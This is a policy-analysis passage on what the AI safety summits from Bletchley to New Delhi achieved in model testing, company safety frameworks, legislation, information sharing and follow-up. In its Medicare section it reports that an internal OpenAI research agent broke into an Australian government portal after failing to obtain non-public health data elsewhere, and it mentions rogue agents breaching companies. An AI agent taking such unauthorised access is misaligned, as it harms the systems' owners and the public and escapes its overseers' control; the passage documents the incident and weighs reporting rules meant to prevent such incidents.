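On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The governments and companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The governments also accepted a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after release, for frontier models "developed within their countries".

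That last phrase made the United States responsible for seeing that American models were evaluated. This was awkward for Britain, which launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, because most of the companies in the room were American. The statement preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but it gave them no right to examine a model before release.

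The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is clearer about what the companies agreed to. They would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and Britain welcomed their commitments to let its institute test models before deployment. Neither document specifies how long before release the testers would get a model, whether they would get it without its safeguards, or what would happen if the results were bad. A UK government press release (2023) nevertheless called the arrangement a "ground-breaking plan".

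In control-loop terms, a company supplies a model and receives findings about what the model can do. The Bletchley arrangement could fail if a company withheld its model or ignored the findings, because the testers had no power to demand access or delay a release.

In late April 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that three of four major developers that had agreed to give the British institute access to their systems before release had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

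American testers later obtained much more access. In May 2026 the British institute's US counterpart, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

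This goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley statement, but the summit probably had little to do with it. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect orders from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and it did not mention Bletchley. The results still lead only to what NIST called "voluntary product improvements".

Outsiders have since found it harder to learn what American testing involves. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The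 Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre, which has been renamed again and is now CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story.

In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. Nearly three years after Bletchley, companies could apparently still decide model by model whether to give the institute access before release.

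Governments can stop a model when they have the legal power to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. The order was a full control action, based on an export-control directive that cited national security, and it did not depend on any summit promise.

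### The pledges companies made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The leaders' declaration of the same day only "notes" the commitments. The signatories included the main American developers, Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, Zhipu in China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025 and that the total is now 20.

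AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, sets out eight commitments. Companies would assess the risks of their frontier models and set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They would explain how they planned to keep risks below those thresholds and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the Paris summit.

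This pledge is much closer to a safety constraint than anything the governments wrote about themselves. It specifies who is responsible, what they must do when a threshold is reached, and when the framework is due. But each company sets its own threshold, measures its own models against it, and decides whether its mitigations are good enough. Home governments could contribute to the thresholds and receive confidential details, but both only "as appropriate". The companies also said their approaches might change as the science develops, and promised to explain any changes publicly.

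The first assessments came out as the deadline passed. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported on 19 February 2025 that most of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet at least one component of the pledge. By this strict standard, a company could publish a framework on time and still fail because one element was missing.

Counting published frameworks gives a more favourable result. By late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, had frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier AI Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failures, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future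 of Life Institute graded seven of the signatories and reported that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework in mid-2026.

Publishing a safety framework does not necessarily commit a company to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic's the highest at 34% and Cohere's the lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, which means that much of the shortfall was in measures at least one competitor had already promised to take.

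These scores rate what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. They also don't measure compliance with the Seoul pledge, because many of the criteria go further than the pledge did. One finding does bear directly on the pledge, in which the companies agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The unsafe-aircraft rule has the same fault, but here the companies wrote the rules themselves.

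The Future of Life Institute assessed companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. On safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The grades are averages of a small panel's judgements, and some of the evidence that companies had implemented their frameworks came from the companies themselves.

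The institute's more important finding, which concerns the strongest promise in the Seoul text, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own red lines. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. In Anthropic's case, the institute objected to version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026.

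The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy contains no exception for competitors' actions. A company accused of breaking it could reply that its approach has evolved, as the text permits, and that it has published its reasons. No one has the authority to decide which reading is right. The main weakness of such a constraint is that the controlled party sets its own limit and can move it once compliance becomes burdensome.

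### The commitments announced in New Delhi

India's IT minister announced a second set of company commitments on 19 February 2026 (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 participants: seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket).

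*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two promises made by frontier AI companies. They would publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems, so that policymakers and researchers could study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They would also test their systems more thoroughly in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts.

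Neither promise limits what a model may do. The first would supply information that could be useful feedback for a labour ministry, but a safety regulator would learn little from it about dangerous capabilities. The second might improve safety indirectly, since safeguards can work less well in languages that developers seldom test. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Nolan that delegates had urgently discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more encouraging and hoped the commitments would start a process leading to binding agreements. The companies have until the next summit to publish the usage information, so it is too early to judge whether they will keep that promise.

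### Which laws borrowed from the summits

According to the chair's summary, some participants at Bletchley expected that voluntary promises would eventually need a legal footing. Since then, the EU, California, New York and South Korea have applied or adopted rules for developers of advanced models. Many of these rules resemble the Seoul pledge, but that may be because summit officials, companies and legislators all drew on the same advisers and ideas about risk management. Good evidence of borrowing would be a provision or official explanation that credits a summit outcome, or a drafting record that shows where the wording came from.

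The EU AI Act's duties to evaluate the most powerful models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents did not come from the Seoul summit. Negotiators agreed the substance of the Act in December 2023, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies made their pledge in Seoul. The Code of Practice, which describes how companies can meet those duties, was not final until July 2025, so parts of it could have come from the pledge.

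Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) state in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the Code built on commitments made at the summits. The claim may well be informed, because organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. But Velasco and colleagues do not identify any provision that came from a summit, and they wrote before the Paris meeting, when the Code was still a draft. The AI Act requires officials to take international approaches into account when they draw up codes, so they could have used the Seoul pledge, but that does not show they did.

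At least one major part of the Code, incident reporting, has no real counterpart in that pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a root cause analysis. They must then send updates every four weeks and keep the records for at least five years. In Seoul, companies promised only to "work toward information sharing".

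In February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, a California state senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The governor vetoed it that September, but a later bill by the same senator, SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to its opening findings, major developers had already made it an industry practice to publish safety frameworks, but voluntary reporting was too inconsistent. The findings show that legislators borrowed from companies. Some companies had published their frameworks because of the Seoul pledge, so the summit may have contributed indirectly to the law.

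New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, draws more on California's law than on the Seoul summit. The governor's office said it built on the California law, and both laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

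South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, and its AI Basic Act resembles one of the summit's commitments, but the resemblance is weak and does not show that the summit influenced the law. The Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, requires companies with very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle. The first Seoul commitment also calls for risk assessment "across the AI lifecycle", but that phrase was common in AI policy long before 2024, and Korean legislators had been debating AI bills for years.

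Britain had the most direct plan to turn the pledges into law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the government intended a bill to make companies' existing voluntary safety commitments legally binding. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier development but had not done so at the time of writing. Britain announced the pledges and has the best documented intention of enforcing them, but it still has no such law.

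### The duty to publish a framework, from pledge to law

Publishing a safety framework began as a company's own initiative and became a duty enforceable by a fine. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) then encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before Bletchley, and seven companies, including Anthropic, did so on 27 October. In Seoul, companies agreed on what a framework should contain and when it was due. The table shows how the duty changed after that.

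| Instrument | When it applies | What a developer must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledge | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Publish a framework on severe risks | None |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Send a framework to the EU's AI Office, if it has signed the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
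| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, then releases one without running the test. Under the Seoul pledge, critics and ministers could object publicly. In California, the attorney general could now sue for a penalty, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. A public authority can therefore learn what the company promised and penalize it for doing something else, which the summit did not provide for.

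But the law enforces only what the company chose to write. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and commitments worded this way are hard to violate. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. A million-dollar fine is also small for a company that spends billions on computing, so the EU's penalty, which grows with turnover, is more likely to influence its decisions.

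The Californian law omits the strongest commitment in the Seoul pledge, which was to withhold a model whose risks the developer cannot reduce. The law binds a company to do this only if the company's own framework promises it, and the company may amend that framework as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. The legal penalty for breaking a framework therefore gives companies a motive to promise less. There is no evidence that this motive led companies to weaken their pause pledges in 2026, and some of them blamed competition. However, the institute did observe companies revising their frameworks as the American and European compliance deadlines approached.

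Under the European route, a developer that has signed the Code sends its framework to the AI Office, so the office may hold a framework that the public has never seen. Mistral has signed the Code but has not published a framework. This breaks the Seoul pledge, but does not show that Mistral has broken European rules. Meta published a framework after Seoul but declined to sign the Code, although the AI Act still applies to it.

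Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments put a lasting alternative in place. That is a little too pessimistic about publication, which California law now requires, but about right for the promise to stop, which no government in the table has made a general rule.

### Did the summits cause any of this?

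Velasco and colleagues believe the summits motivated companies and governments to act. They argue that the attention of heads of state gave safety teams inside the companies more influence and encouraged cooperation across the industry. They offer this as a judgement and do not trace the effect through any particular company's decisions.

However, Ritchie and colleagues point out that the Seoul pledges drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) likewise describes companies as introducing the frameworks, and governments and industry as recognising their importance in Seoul. The companies' Seoul promises on outside testing, protecting unreleased model weights and marking AI-generated audio and images closely follow an even older list, which leading developers agreed with the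 White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on that list and finds clear differences between the first seven to sign and those that joined later.

The companies that published frameworks first therefore provide little evidence of the summits' influence. Even their timing is ambiguous, since Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul meeting and may have been preparing for it. The later publishers provide better evidence. Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published a framework by late 2025, and seven of those ten had none when they signed. Several of the seven published within days of the Paris deadline, which is hard to explain as coincidence.

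A comparison with companies outside the pledge is less conclusive. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have no published framework, but the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published one by late 2025 either, so conditions in China may explain all five cases better than the pledge does. Companies that already meant to publish were probably also more willing to sign, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was.

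The summits' most plausible effect was to speed up the spread of a practice that a few companies had invented. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates both published frameworks after signing, and did so before either the European or the Californian duty applied. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed the same text on the same day but had not published one by late 2025.

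## What information the summits make governments share

Governments can't regulate frontier AI well without knowing what the models are doing, and companies hold most of that knowledge. Some of it reaches the national institutes that test models, often one institute at a time. At the summits, governments have said several times they would share what they know, but those statements cover three different kinds of information.

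A report on a particular model or incident describes something that somebody observed. For example, testers may have got a model to help make a nerve agent, or an AI agent may have broken into a server on a known date. A testing method is a way of finding such things out, and includes the datasets, software and scoring rules. A scientific assessment, such as the International AI Safety Report that the summits commissioned, reviews what researchers know about AI in general.

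Only a report on a particular model or incident can serve as feedback, because only such a report describes the current state of something a controller is responsible for, as a temperature reading does for a thermostat. Testing methods can improve control by making measurements more accurate, and scientific assessments can improve it by explaining how AI systems behave in general, but neither describes the current state of a particular system.

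Even an accurate report may go to a body with no power to act on it, a flaw that Leveson and Thomas warn about. Suppose British testers discover that an American model's safeguards fail when users write in Swahili, and alert Kenya's government. Kenya can't order the developer to retrain the model, so the warning is only "other input" for that purpose. But Kenya's health ministry could keep the model out of public hospitals, and the warning is feedback for that decision if it reaches the ministry.

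### What leaders said they might share

The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which reproduces the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration, contains the most detailed passage on sharing. In paragraph 2.3, the leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a shared intent to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Paragraph 2.4 lists what these steps "may include", so a government could take none of the listed steps and still keep to the statement.

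| Step in paragraph 2.4 | Further qualifier | Information it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Take advantage of existing initiatives | None | Unspecified |
| Strengthen each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance | None | Mostly testing methods |
| Share information about models, including their capabilities, limitations and risks | "as appropriate" | Reports on particular models |
| Monitor AI harms and safety incidents | None | Reports on incidents, if a government passes them on |
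| Exchange or jointly create evaluations, datasets and criteria | "where appropriate" | Testing methods |
| Establish shared technical resources | For advancing the science of AI safety | Testing methods |
| Promote research security practices | "appropriate" practices | None |

Sharing information about models comes closest to feedback. If the American government told the Australian government that a new model was unusually good at hacking, Australia could warn the agencies that run its public websites. But the leaders did not specify which models they meant, who would receive the information, or whether it should arrive before a model's release. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves these decisions to the government that holds the information. It is also unclear whether the phrase qualifies the whole item or only the word "risks". If it qualifies only "risks", governments would have the most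 discretion over sharing the most useful part of the information.

The item on incidents looks firmer than it is because it has no qualifier of its own. The leaders wrote about monitoring incidents but did not mention reporting them to anyone. A government could therefore keep a thorough register of AI accidents, show it to nobody, and still do what the item describes.

Exchanging evaluations is a more concrete idea. An evaluation here is a test that others can run, such as a set of virology questions with a marking scheme. A government that receives one can test the models used in its own country, but it doesn't learn what the sender found. The leaders gave no examples of shared technical resources, which might be software or computing power. The last item, research security, generally means protecting sensitive work from theft and misuse, so it gives governments a reason to share less.

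In the next paragraph the leaders said they intended to "report progress", meaning progress in their own cooperation, so such a report would resemble the signal at Three Mile Island that power had reached the valve.

Ministers used firmer wording the following day, but only for methods. In paragraph 1.6 of the AI Seoul Summit ministerial statement, they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate" through their AI safety institutes, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. The paragraph does not mention information about particular models. The institutes have since done roughly what the ministers planned.

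### The network of institutes

The leaders ended the Statement of Intent with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They founded it six months later, in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK Government's December 2025 press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, only Kenya had not joined the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had joined it but are not members of the network themselves, although the EU is.

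The United States chaired the members' first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million there for research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as faked images. This money did not fund any reporting system.

American, British and Singaporean testers had also prepared a pilot exercise for the meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already published, on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented answers that a supplied document did not support. The main lesson was that small differences in how a team set up the model could change its scores. In a second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, institutes put harmful requests to two openly available models in ten languages and found the safeguards slightly weaker outside English. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested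 AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Testers learned that they needed to read through the steps an agent had taken, because the final result might not show how the agent had reached it.

The organisers designed these exercises to improve testing, so they did not rank the models or judge whether any was safe to release. Using published models for the first two exercises was sensible because no company had to trust ten governments with confidential information, but it also meant the governments learned little about the unreleased systems that worried them most.

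Britain and the United States provide the best example of two governments sharing findings about particular frontier models. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But they did so under a bilateral agreement from April 2024, a month before the Statement of Intent, and the other members of the network took no part.

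In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their own names. Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK Government presented the change as a re-focus on the science of measurement, and the new name describes what the network does more accurately than the old one did.

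The members' next product was a list of eight points on which they agreed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published it in February 2026 as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the US standards agency, NIST, announced it in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. Evaluators should also check transcripts for errors, consider different languages and cultures, and make the main findings clear to policymakers.

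In July 2026 the network completed its first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and its members met in Seoul around the same time. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guide is mainly for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor its customers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, how to keep settings and scoring comparable between teams, how to bring out a model's full ability, and what to record. The members plan further guides, particularly on agents.

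### What members may exchange, and China's position

The network has not settled what its members should tell one another. One of the five open questions on its February list is what information evaluators should share and what they should withhold. AISI explains that openness about methods can help people reproduce a dangerous capability.

The Canadian institute has since proposed an answer, which AISI describes as a case for maximum transparency with some exceptions. Under the proposal, evaluators should state the purpose of a test and how they carried it out. They should withhold datasets about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards or cyberattacks, and anything they learn about getting past a model's safeguards. One reason is to prevent misuse, and another is to prevent contamination, where a model trained on the test questions gets a score that overstates its ability.

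These exceptions make sense for publication, but they cover much of what another government would most want to know. Members could still exchange the withheld material in confidence, but the February list contains no request that they do so and no procedure for notifying other members of an incident.

China is not part of the network. It did not sign on to any of the Seoul texts, so the information-sharing plans governments made there never applied to it. It has, however, contributed to the scientific assessment by nominating an expert to the panel that advised on the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

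The United States and China have dealt with AI incidents outside the summits. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments around the UN's meetings in September 2026, and treats it as separate from the efforts of like-minded states and the UN's own processes. That same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The US government therefore seems willing to discuss incidents with China, but unwilling to let such discussions grow into a general system.

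### What the Trusted AI Commons holds

China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions several voluntary platforms for sharing. Its passage on secure and trusted AI includes one of these, the Trusted AI Commons. In the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, governments describe the Commons as a collaborative platform for technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices, which "all can access and adapt to their contexts". A voluntary guidance note accompanies it.

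Everything in that description is a testing method or an aid to using one. The New Delhi governments did not mention test results, accidents or warnings about particular models. A benchmark does contain some information about risk, because its designers chose which failures to test for, but it can't show that a given model has failed until somebody runs it and reports the score.

Open access also limits what the Commons can hold. The Canadian institute's exceptions would keep the most sensitive tests out of any public collection, and a company would be unlikely to describe an undisclosed security flaw there. The Commons is more useful for ordinary problems, such as checking whether a medical chatbot works in Bengali. Most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text are outside the ten-member network, and a free set of tools may be the most practical thing on offer to them.

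### The Medicare breach

An accident in June 2026 shows what these arrangements leave out. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

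| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal, early in the morning Australian time | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff notice the email | 84 |
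| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it had responded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

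Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes OpenAI as having waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, though the company apparently didn't know about it for much of that time. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. The AI Safety Institute heard about the breach after 92 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it sent its email, and about nine more while the news made its way through the Australian government. Even a perfect disclosure rule could have removed only the last 38 days or so, because shortening the rest would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely.

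OpenAI chose the most obscure of several possible reporting routes, an inbox where the public sends tips about security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed its email for almost 36 hours. The company could have gone directly to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) has a division on sharing information voluntarily with that official. OpenAI could also have told Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose role, according to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, is to monitor and test AI, share information on emerging risks and harms, and advise ministers and regulators.

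The summits had helped to create a route for sharing information through the US government. Australia and the United States both joined the Statement of Intent, and both belong to the network. OpenAI could have told the American centre that tests frontier models, that centre could have told its Australian counterpart, and the Australian centre could have called Services Australia. No summit text required any of these steps.

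OpenAI was not a party to the Statement of Intent, and in its own Seoul pledge it had promised only to work towards information sharing. The governments had said their cooperation "may include" incident monitoring, but they had not agreed to notify a country where an incident took place. In paragraph 2 of the statement, the leaders praised their institutions for advancing the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems", and the agent was neither commercially nor publicly available. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an internal model could point to that phrase, although paragraph 2.4 does not repeat it.

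Laws outside Australia would probably not have filled the gap. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the breach injured nobody and may well have fallen outside the definition. Even if it had been reported to the Californian authorities, that would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

The usefulness of a report also depends on what its recipient can do. Services Australia controls its own portal, so OpenAI's email gave it feedback it could act on, and it began strengthening its defences within days of reading it. The vulnerability had been open to any other attacker for the previous twelve weeks. No Australian body had authority over OpenAI's training and testing of agents. If the AI Safety Institute had heard about the breach on the first morning, it could have advised ministers and warned other agencies, but it couldn't have made OpenAI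 stop the experiment. The US government had more power over the company, as the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 that same month suggests. If OpenAI had reported to only one of the two countries, that government therefore couldn't have fixed the whole problem.

Australia is now building the missing channel through its own law. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of how the government had handled the incident. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting obligations, their thresholds, and AI firms' duties to notify the government. The department also mentioned Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", but did not refer to the summits or the network.

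The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), published on a site that tracks AI incidents, quotes the recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another recommendation concerns legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, such as the agent's failed attempt on the health institute shortly before it got into the Medicare portal. OpenAI might have stopped the agent in time if it had been watching for such attempts.

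Ministers went further than the recommendation and announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", as Information Age reported. They plan to introduce the legislation in 2027. A regulator with those powers could both receive a report and act on it, so the plan fits Leveson's conditions much better than anything in the summit texts. But it would cover only what companies tell Australia. If an agent broke into a Kenyan government server next, Kenya would still depend on the developer or another government choosing to tell it.

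### What shared methods can do without incident reports

The network's work on testing methods has been worthwhile, because a report from abroad is of little use to people who don't know how the testers got their results. Suppose Japanese testers find that a model completes 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, while Canadian testers find 60 per cent. The model may have changed between the tests, or the Canadians may have given it more time and better tools. The pilot exercise showed that such differences in set-up matter even when everyone tests the same model. Governments need agreed settings and scoring rules before they can compare findings.

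Methods also let a country produce its own feedback. An institute that knows how to test a model in Swahili can examine the systems that local banks and clinics use and take the results to a ministry with authority over them. It doesn't need a foreign government's permission, and if the model is publicly available, it doesn't need the developer's cooperation either. For most countries, this testing is a more realistic source of information than confidential reports from Washington or London.

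Sharing methods is also politically easier, because a government can share a scoring guide without exposing a company's secrets or admitting to a failure. That probably explains why the network could agree on eight points about evaluation while it was still undecided about what to disclose. Working together on tests may lead officials to trust each other with more sensitive material, as the British and American institutes already do, but there is little public evidence from the network's first two years that this is happening among all ten members.

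France's institute has proposed a useful standard for judging such work. Its paper on how evaluators should use limited resources, which AISI summarises, recommends first asking what decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change it. This is close to what Leveson and Thomas ask of feedback. A shared method meets this standard if a hospital regulator uses it to decide which chatbots to allow, but it is harder to see how it could if the results appear in a report that no one with authority requested.

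No evaluation method would have alerted Australia to the Medicare breach. Tests can show that an agent can break into a government portal, but not that it did so in June. Outsiders also could not test the agent, because OpenAI kept it internal. Shared methods could still help with the reporting rules that Australia now wants. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, how to grade its severity, and which records a developer must keep so that others can reconstruct an agent's steps. The network has already written guidance on logs for ordinary evaluations, and its planned work on agents could extend that guidance to accidents.

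## Whether anyone checks that summit promises are kept

Governments have no guidance for checking their summit promises comparable to the detailed guidance the institutes have written for checking AI models. Without feedback on whether anyone carried out its last command, a controller can't sensibly choose the next one. A review needs at least a date, something to report, and someone required to collect and read the reports.

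### What the summit texts provide

| Text | What governments wrote about follow-up | Date | Who collects the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | They "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | 2024 | Nobody |
| Seoul, leaders | They look forward to the summit in France and, in the annex, intend to "report progress" | None for the report | Nobody |
| Seoul, ministers | They hope to develop proposals on risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit | Nobody |
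| Paris | They look forward to other AI events "to follow up on our commitments" | When those events take place | Nobody |
| New Delhi | They look forward to cooperation for "translating these aspirations into concrete actions" | None | Nobody |

The promise to "report progress" in the UK Government copy of the Seoul annex does not specify a recipient or format, so a government could keep it by making a remark at a conference. The final version of the Paris statement, AI Action Summit (2025), lists four events where governments might follow up: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. It does not list the next summit in the series, in India. Other organisers run the four listed events for other participants, and nobody had to put the Paris commitments on the programme.

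One sentence in the host's summary from Bletchley makes a named party responsible for follow-up. In it, the UK government wrote that it "will act to progress the conclusions reached at the Summit", but it didn't say how or when it would account for this. Participants also agreed to return to some more ambitious ideas at later summits, including that developers might have to prove certain models safe before deploying them. That idea does not appear in the Seoul or Paris texts, so outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected it or never discussed it.

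None of the texts sets a review date or makes anyone responsible for a review, and the summit series has no permanent secretariat to do one. Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues proposed technical and ministerial meetings between summits to track progress on earlier commitments. The next summit is on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to OFCOM Switzerland's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and organisations preparing for it are asking for similar follow-up. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) calls for a few practical results with a credible follow-up mechanism. In consultations described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, participants from Asia asked whether anyone would track earlier commitments and carry them forward to Geneva.

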